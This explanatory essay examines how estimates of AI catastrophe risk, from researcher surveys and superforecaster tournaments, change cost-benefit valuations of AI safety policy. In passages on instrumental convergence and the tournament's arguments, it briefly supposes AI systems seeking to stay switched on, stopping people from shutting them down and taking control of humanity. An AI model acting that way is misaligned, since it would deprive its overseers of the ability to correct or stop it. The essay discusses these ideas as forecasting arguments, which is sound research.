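# How the assumed probability of AI catastrophe changes what policy analyses recommend

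## How a probability of catastrophe enters a policy valuation

Some AI researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how much it would be worth paying to reduce that risk, using the cost-benefit methods that governments apply to road safety and air pollution. Those methods require a catastrophe probability, p, which is the chance someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe outcome within a stated period. Published values of p range from under 1% to over 50%.

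Suppose a government asks two analysts to assess a safety programme that would cost $1,000 per American, or about $340 billion in total, and would remove one hundredth of the risk of AI catastrophe. The analysts agree on these figures and value a life at $10 million, but they differ on the probability of catastrophe, p. One puts p at 0.4%, finds the programme worth $400 per person and advises against it. The other puts p at 50%, finds it worth $50,000 per person and strongly recommends it.

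### Expected loss and the price of a small risk

Both analysts use an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In a country of 340 million people, a 0.4% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 1.36 million lives, and a 50% chance is an expected loss of 170 million. Each figure is an average over the futures that the evidence leaves open, and neither describes an actual outcome, since the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing this by imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are unsure about, and counting the fraction in which a policy averts a disaster.

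To compare lives with dollars, analysts can use the value of a statistical life, the sum governments already use to price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* illustrates how it is calculated. Suppose researchers ask 100,000 people what each would pay to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. The group would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

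Shulman and Thornley describe two ways researchers estimate these payments. Researchers can ask people directly, or they can observe how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and how much customers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. To value a regulation, analysts add up the small risk reductions it brings across the whole affected population, as the EPA (2024) explains in its guidelines for economic analyses. They call the total a number of lives saved and multiply it by the price per life.

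The value of a statistical life varies modestly by agency and year. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Most of the AI literature uses a round $10 million. Using $14.2 million instead would raise every sum below by 42%, which is small compared with the more than hundredfold gap in p.

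### The three factors of an estimate

Any estimate of what a safety measure is worth multiplies three things:

benefit per person = δ0 × φ × V

Here δ0 is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe without extra action; φ is the share of that risk the measure removes; and V is the value of what it saves. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the formula to a 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a life valued at $10 million. If the catastrophe comes in ten years, that person will have 30 years left to lose, worth $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a baseline risk of 1%, half of it removable, the benefit is 1% × ½ × 120, or 0.6 of a year's consumption.

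Because the factors multiply, an estimate of the removable share, φ, that is ten times too high makes the answer ten times too high, just as the same error in the probability, δ0, would. The removable share is hardly better known than the probability. In his simulations, Jones lets it range from 0 to 100 percent.

Shulman and Thornley put a single number on the product of the first two factors, the baseline and the share. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI would cut the chance of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. With a world population under 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that, which comes to about 181,500 lives across 330 million people. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth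 $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the package's projected cost of $400 billion.

This calculation does not use the baseline risk directly, but whether a cut of 0.1 percentage points is believable depends on it. For a measure aimed at AI alone, 0.1 points is a fiftieth of a 5% baseline and more than a quarter of a 0.38% baseline. If the baseline is 0.05%, no measure could achieve a cut that large. Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates need not be accurate, and that it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. They are right, but the lowest published figures for AI are close enough to such a value that one has to check whether they exceed it.

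Two choices lower the third factor, V. Both calculations count only American lives, although preventing extinction would protect everyone else too, and Jones's main result gives no weight to future generations. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) raises a doubt that would also lower V. Pricing extinction with the value of a statistical life assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses, and public spending does not suggest that governments act on this assumption. By Chevalier's rough count, the United States spent about $3 billion, a generous estimate, and thereby cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

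Chevalier does not conclude that $0.75 million is the right price. Asteroid budgets do not show whether people really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or are just bad at judging tiny probabilities. Even if she had shown that V should be ten times lower, moving p from 50% to 0.38% would change the answer by more, a factor of about 130.

### What the formula gives at 0.38%, 5% and 50%

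In this example, V stays at $10 million, the policy removes the whole risk, and only the probability varies. The three probabilities below come from superforecasters (generalist forecasters with top records on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions), the median AI researcher in surveys, and the pessimistic end of the safety specialists. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000.

| Risk removed | Value per American | In years of GDP per person | Per year, if spread over 20 years |
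|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $38,000 | 0.45 | $1,900 (2% of GDP per person) |
| 5% | $500,000 | 5.9 | $25,000 (29%) |
| 50% | $5 million | 59 | $250,000 (294%) |

The top row looks like a large but ordinary public programme. The middle row would require spending on the scale of a war economy, though people could in principle pay it over the decades of remaining life that it buys. Nobody could pay the sum in the bottom row. An American who paid the full $85,000 every year for 40 years would have paid $3.4 million, less than the $5 million the formula gives.

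So $5 million cannot be a willingness to pay, which has to be a sum the person could actually pay. The error is to apply a rate derived from small risks to a very large one. The value of a statistical life comes from payments of perhaps $100 for very small changes in risk, and the EPA notes that its regulations typically reduce risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 per year. A person hardly notices giving up $100, but removing a risk thousands of times larger at the same rate would mean giving up the car, then the house, then food, and each further dollar would be harder to give up. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) sets out the standard result that a person will pay less for each additional unit of safety as the total amount bought grows, because their budget is limited.

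Models of AI risk therefore add a budget limit. In Jones's, consumption and safety spending together cannot exceed income, and consumption becomes more precious as it shrinks. How quickly it does so depends on the utility curvature, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones sets γ at 2. A short calculation with that value shows what the limit does. Let x be the figure in the table's third column, the value of removing the risk in years of income, and let a be the largest fraction of one year's income that a person would give up for it. When γ is 2, giving up a fraction a costs a/(1 − a) in the same units. Setting this equal to x gives

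a = x / (1 + x)

People would pay 31%, 85% and 98% of one year's income to eliminate risks of 0.38%, 5% and 50%, respectively. The probabilities differ by a factor of about 130, but the payments differ by a factor of only about three. Once the payment is large, a higher probability can no longer raise it in proportion. These figures are not spending recommendations, because the calculation assumes that the money removes the entire risk and that people pay in a single year.

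The same bend appears in earlier work on the pandemic. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much of a year's consumption a society should be willing to give up to avoid the deaths from Covid-19. At an average mortality rate of 0.44% their answer was 28%. At 0.81%, nearly double, it was 41%, less than half as much again. (The virus mostly killed people with fewer years left to lose, so these levels do not compare directly with the ones above.)

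A weaker effect, which economists call the dead-anyway effect, works in the opposite direction: someone who will probably die has little reason to save money. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette, in which a rational player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, although each payment removes one bullet. If money is worth nothing to the dead, a person facing a 50% chance of death should pay about twice as much for a small cut in risk as a person facing almost no risk. That assumption is more reasonable than usual in the case of extinction, since there would be no heirs. Still, doubling what people would pay does not raise it to $5 million, and they still cannot pay more than they own.

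### How much to spend, and whether to slow down

So far the only cost has been money. That fits policy questions about how much a society should spend on making advanced AI safer, given that companies will build it. The answer to such a question is a mitigation share, s, the fraction of GDP to spend each year on reducing the risk. As long as money can remove the same share of the risk, a higher p never justifies spending less. An analyst may not need a very high p to recommend action, either. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that people don't have to believe in a 90% chance of disaster to want to act, because even 1% justifies economically large measures.

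Whether to slow AI down, or stop it, is a different question, and there AI's benefits stand on the other side of the scale. A society that halts AI loses whatever growth and medicine AI would have brought. Jones took up this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest form the choice is between a life without AI, worth V0, and a life with AI, worth the larger sum V1 but carrying a one-time probability p of ending at once. Going ahead is better when (1 − p) × V1 exceeds V0, that is, when p is below

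δ* = 1 − V0/V1

This δ* is the risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which the model still recommends going ahead. It depends entirely on how much better AI makes life. The cutoff is about 4% if AI makes a lifetime 4% more valuable, and 25% if AI makes it a third more valuable. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of Jones's results from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports a rise of this size, from 4% to 25% or more, when Jones assumed that AI would also halve mortality. So two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% can disagree about whether to stop because only one of them expects AI to cure cancer.

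A small change in the assumed risk can also reverse the recommendation. In another of Jones's examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year, which makes people more than 50 times richer after 40 years, but it also carries a 1% probability of catastrophe each year (the annual risk, h), which accumulates to about 33% over the same period. With γ at 1, the logarithmic case, people in the model accept that chance of killing everyone. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the best choice is never to run AI at all. Few analysts would claim to be able to tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one. A probability is also useless without its period, since a 1% chance per year and a 1% chance in total are very different inputs.

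To decide how long to slow down AI development, an analyst needs to estimate p both with and without the delay. A ten-year delay means losing ten years of AI's benefits, including the lives it would have saved, and it improves safety only if the risk is lower at the end. Someone who puts p at 50% and thinks that waiting would not change it has a case for abandoning AI altogether, but not for a pause.

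### Whose probability to use

Some analysts take the probability of catastrophe from surveys of AI researchers, in which the median answer is 5% or, on some wordings of the question, 10%. Others rely on superforecasters, whose estimates are below 1%. Safety specialists have generally given higher estimates. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% over the next century and Joseph Carlsmith's more than 10% before 2070, and the most pessimistic specialists give more than 50%. Some people think policy decisions about AI should not depend on any such number. Jones cites the researchers' 5% or 10% as a reason to take the problem seriously, but sets his baseline risk at 1%, which he calls relatively conservative.

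## The case for using AI researchers' survey answers

The researchers' 5% and 10% come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which a research project called AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Someone who needs a value of p has good reasons to start there. Thousands of people who work on the technology have taken part, whereas the best-known superforecaster estimate comes from 88 people. AI Impacts publishes its questions word for word and has hardly changed them, so anyone can check what respondents were asked and compare one year with another. It also invites every author it can reach from a fixed list of leading conferences and journals, whatever they think about risk. Surveying only AI safety specialists would in effect select people by opinion, because those who think the danger is negligible rarely enter that field.

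### Four surveys in eight years

In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues sent the first survey to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About a fifth, 352 people, replied. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

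In 2022 the team surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. This time the team also asked some respondents more directly how likely advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They asked others how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause that outcome. The medians were 5% and 10%, though only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second.

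*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the much larger survey of October 2023. The researchers invited authors from six venues instead of two, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. A third version of the direct question added a time limit, "within the next 100 years". Each respondent got one of the three versions at random, and everyone got the older question about long-run effects.

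| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming machines that outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

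AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues and got 2,052 responses (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The organisers think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

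### Why the median jumps and the mean is so high

Mentioning loss of control did not double researchers' estimates of the risk, although the median in the 2023 table is 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question. People answer in round numbers, and hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of the respondents give at least 10%. On the general question 47% did, and on the loss-of-control question 51% did. With samples of this size, a gap of four points could even be chance, although the same pattern had appeared in 2022.

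The median's rise from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 is a similar jump. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% went from about 47% to 51%, and the mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. An analyst who used the median as the baseline risk would have doubled the estimated value of every safety measure because of this small shift. The median can also stay the same when opinion changes. On the long-run question, the share giving at least 10% to "extremely bad" fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% both times.

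The mean is higher than the median because answers can't go below 0% but can go far above the median of 5%. On the general question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the researchers' answers with those of AI models. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as in the survey, and the last person would account for 13 of the 16.2 points. In the real data, the 47% who gave at least 10% must have averaged roughly 30%. Using the mean or the median in a model is a choice about pooling (combining several people's probabilities into one), and here it changes p by a factor of about three.

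### What other surveys add

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a lower estimate from a similar group. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the long-run question. Of the 2,652 they contacted, 524 took part, a higher response rate than AI Impacts got in 2022 or 2023. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. An analyst who used 2% instead of 5% as the baseline risk would value every safety measure 60% lower.

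Most of the recent surveys don't ask for a probability, so they can't replace these figures, but they show where extinction ranks among researchers' worries. In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who each picked the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Both results are consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a person can put 10% on catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes. In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents thought that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

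In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, as Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This figure is a share of people rather than a probability, so its closeness to AI Impacts' 10% is a coincidence. It leaves out researchers who think a very bad outcome is possible but don't expect one.

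The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey could express the third group's view only by skipping the question, and hardly any did.

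Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

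Field's result has two possible explanations. Sceptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the arguments weak at first sight might not bother to study them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result is a problem for treating the median researcher's answer as an expert judgement, since many of the researchers haven't encountered the arguments they are supposed to be judging.

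### The people who didn't answer

Between 79% and 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the medians are too high. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the organisers framed the extinction questions and to the organisers' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns.

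Grace responds to criticisms of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its methods. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that a question about extinction was coming. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions. Safety specialists probably do respond more readily than others, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so specialists made up roughly a tenth of respondents at most. The respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%. Grace answers the concern about pleasing funders by saying that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

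AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would lower the overall result.

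All this makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5% median. It is weaker evidence against the opposite problem, that researchers who think such surveys are silly or harmful refuse to take part. Grace knows of a few, and based on a tiny informal poll she thought they might be about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts there are that many. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes. By a rough calculation, the true median would be below 5% if about one in six non-respondents had stayed away out of scepticism and all the others resembled the respondents. That share is higher than Grace's guess, but not by enough to rule it out.

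### Answers that don't fit together

The respondents' answers to different questions are harder to defend. In 2023 they gave a mean probability of 9% to an "extremely bad" effect, on the assumption that machines come to outdo humans at every task, and 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment, without that assumption. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, and the assumption should make both more likely. A plausible explanation is that the first question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less room for a high number on any one of them. The medians agree, and Grace and colleagues reasonably call the answers close. But an analyst who uses means can nearly double p by choosing the second question.

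The loss-of-control question also had a higher median answer than the question about AI advances in general, in both 2022 and 2023. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general.

The discrepancies are much larger for questions about timing. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. For tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away when AI Impacts asked for the probability by given years, but 17 years away when it asked for the year at which the probability would reach given levels.

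Grace and colleagues asked the same question in several ways to expose such effects, and they accept that effects this large count against the accuracy of the forecasts. Grace defends the risk figures by pointing out that they varied much less than the dates, with medians of 5% or 10% on every wording.

The researchers' answers might be steady and still far too high, if people write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Karger and colleagues (2023) found that members of the public gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and given an answer box in the form "1 in X". Grace finds it hard to believe that this explains the researchers' answers. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. And if people who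 wrote 5% meant less than 1%, it is unclear what the many who wrote 10% or 50% meant. These arguments are good but untested, and AI Impacts could test them by showing the lightning example to a random group of its respondents.

### Whether building AI helps in forecasting its effects

AI researchers know how the systems work and how quickly they have improved. But whether AI kills everyone also depends on what companies and governments do with it, and a computer vision specialist may know no more about that than other educated people. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that experts have often forecast badly even in their own subjects. Respondents' forecasts have also changed a good deal between surveys. The combined forecast of when machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task moved from 2060 in the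 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

While those dates moved, the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This may be a settled judgement, or it may be what people write when something seems unlikely but too serious to dismiss. The second reading better fits the answers of respondents who had barely thought about the subject, who also gave 5%. Their answers are Grace's best evidence that worried researchers didn't skew the sample, but they also suggest that the median depends little on expertise. In Grace's favour, the respondents who had thought about the subject most gave somewhat higher probabilities, so reflection doesn't seem to remove the worry.

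Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush a technology or to regulate it already depends on guesses about its benefits and harms, and she would rather use the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. Averages of many poor guesses are sometimes quite accurate. She also points out, correctly, that the surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. But she treats the figures as rough estimates, and thinks the right response is usually "urgent more dedicated analysis" rather than a policy built on the exact numbers. That is sensible advice for a minister deciding whether the risk deserves attention, but it is less useful to an analyst who has to choose one value of p and could cite researchers' answers in support of 2%, 5%, 10% or 16%.

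## The case for using superforecasters' lower estimates

Researchers can measure forecasting skill, and superforecasters have scored well for years. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%. That difference can reverse a decision. The safety programme in the opening example, which costs $1,000 per American and removes a hundredth of the risk, breaks even if the probability is 1%. It is worth $5,000 per person at 5% and $380 at 0.38%.

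### Why a forecasting record might matter

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting competition that the US intelligence community funded in the early 2010s. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities on questions about elections, wars and economies, scored the answers once the outcomes were known, and called the top 2% superforecasters. If luck alone had put them there, their scores would have fallen back in later years. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that they kept performing well over several years of geopolitical forecasting (cited in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Nobody has comparable scores for the thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys.

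Tetlock's group also trained forecasters to avoid common errors by starting from how often similar events had happened before, revising in small steps as news came in, and looking for reasons they might be wrong. Superforecasters have no professional stake in AI, whereas a safety researcher's career depends on the danger being serious, and an engineer at an AI company has reasons to think the work is safe.

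Specialists also have a poor forecasting record. In a 2005 study of political forecasts, Tetlock found that experts did hardly better than well-read outsiders, and that those who explained everything by one big theory did worst. Part of the question about AI is also close to what superforecasters are good at, because whether an AI system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it depends on armies, governments and supply chains as well as software.

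### The 2022 tournament

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological threats. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, and revised both the forecasts and their written reasons. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, hoping the two groups would learn from each other.

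Participants forecast two kinds of disaster, which Rose Hadshar defines in a post she wrote with the Institute. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a world population below 5,000.

Ordinary prizes don't work for such questions, because nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right in 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize after extinction. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. Someone who thinks the others are careful and well informed should expect their answers to be near the truth, so working out the truth is a good way to predict them. But participants could also score well just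 by knowing what the others tend to think. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who predict others' answers well also forecast short-range events well, but none yet for long-range events.

These were the median answers of the 88 superforecasters and of the AI experts, about 30 people:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
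| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, covers 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI, pooled across all the groups. Among forecasters who gave an answer above zero, one in twenty put the risk by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and the lowest answer was about 1 in 100 billion.

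Hadshar collects arguments for low estimates from the teams' notes, and many of them are about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to peoples who have no contact with the outside world. An AI system that wanted power or resources would gain little by hunting them down. Participants also expected people to fight back, to regulate AI, and to keep it away from nuclear weapons. Those with higher estimates replied that AI systems might improve themselves very quickly, that they would have a reason to stop people from switching them off, and that only one attempt would have to succeed.

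The argument about the Sahara is a good one against extinction, but it does not address whether AI could take control and leave the survivors powerless, an outcome that AI Impacts included in its direct questions. It also does little to rule out a catastrophe short of extinction, which an analyst who counts deaths should include. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for catastrophe, which is only roughly valid, leaves a 1.75% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not nearly everyone. This adds at least 0.175 percentage points to each person's risk of death and brings the total to about 0.56%. If the programme in the opening example cut both risks by a hundredth, it would be worth about $560 per person.

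The superforecasters who gave these low estimates still wanted to spend money on AI safety. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, so they probably thought AI safety was underfunded relative to the risk.

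### Why nobody was persuaded

Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

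The failure to agree may also reflect how the tournament was run. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning and many superforecasters who suspected that AI was overhyped. Other participants described slow comment threads and hasty notes. One said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the failure to agree is weak evidence of how strong either side's arguments were.

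The experts were also an unusual group. One recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists. According to comments on the Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the AI experts' 3% is not a neutral measure of expert opinion, and its gap from the superforecasters' 0.38% may be due as much to who signed up as to forecasting skill.

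### What happened to the short-run forecasts

Some of the forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 of 172 questions (a total that apparently counts each date separately). Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

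| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. On that result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now trust the experts' forecasts nearly four times as much. Combining all four outcomes would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1 if they were independent. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the actual ratio is much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

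Both groups expected too little of AI but too much of clean energy, where the experts were further off. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters' caution about new technology made their forecasts more accurate here, though it made them less accurate on AI.

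Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group did better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These results weaken the main argument for preferring superforecasters. They may well be better than experts at questions about elections, but they weren't more accurate on this tournament's subjects over two or three years.

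### The 2026 panel

Superforecasters have since become more impressed with AI. In 2025 they still expected less of it than experts did. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts 20%, that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would speed up threefold by 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the April and May 2026 results from the Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, superforecasters had raised their forecast for AI in 2040 by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as experts had. Both groups gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Institute defines as AI that outperforms top professionals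 at nearly all non-physical work, will exist before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. The panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

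In the panel's next round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62%. The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe as the tournament defined it, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. The Institute's summary gives only the experts' catastrophe forecasts, so it does not update the superforecasters' 2.13%.

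### If they were wrong about progress, were they wrong about the danger?

A forecaster who expects AI to stay weak for decades will also expect it to be fairly harmless, so a mistaken forecast of progress should also distort their estimate of the risk. The tournament's organisers collected evidence on the size of this effect in a follow-up survey, which 78 superforecasters answered. In the tournament, the median forecast of these 78 for AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. When they were asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median was 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

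Slow timelines therefore explain a factor of about four. The rest of the gap comes from doubt that AGI would kill everyone, which no benchmark has tested. The 1% estimate may still be too low for someone who now expects AGI in the 2030s, because it assumes only that AGI arrives by 2070, and a much later arrival would leave more time to prepare. Even so, an analyst who trusts superforecasters and expects AGI within a few decades has better reason to use 1% than 0.38%. In the opening example, the programme's benefits equal its costs at 1%.

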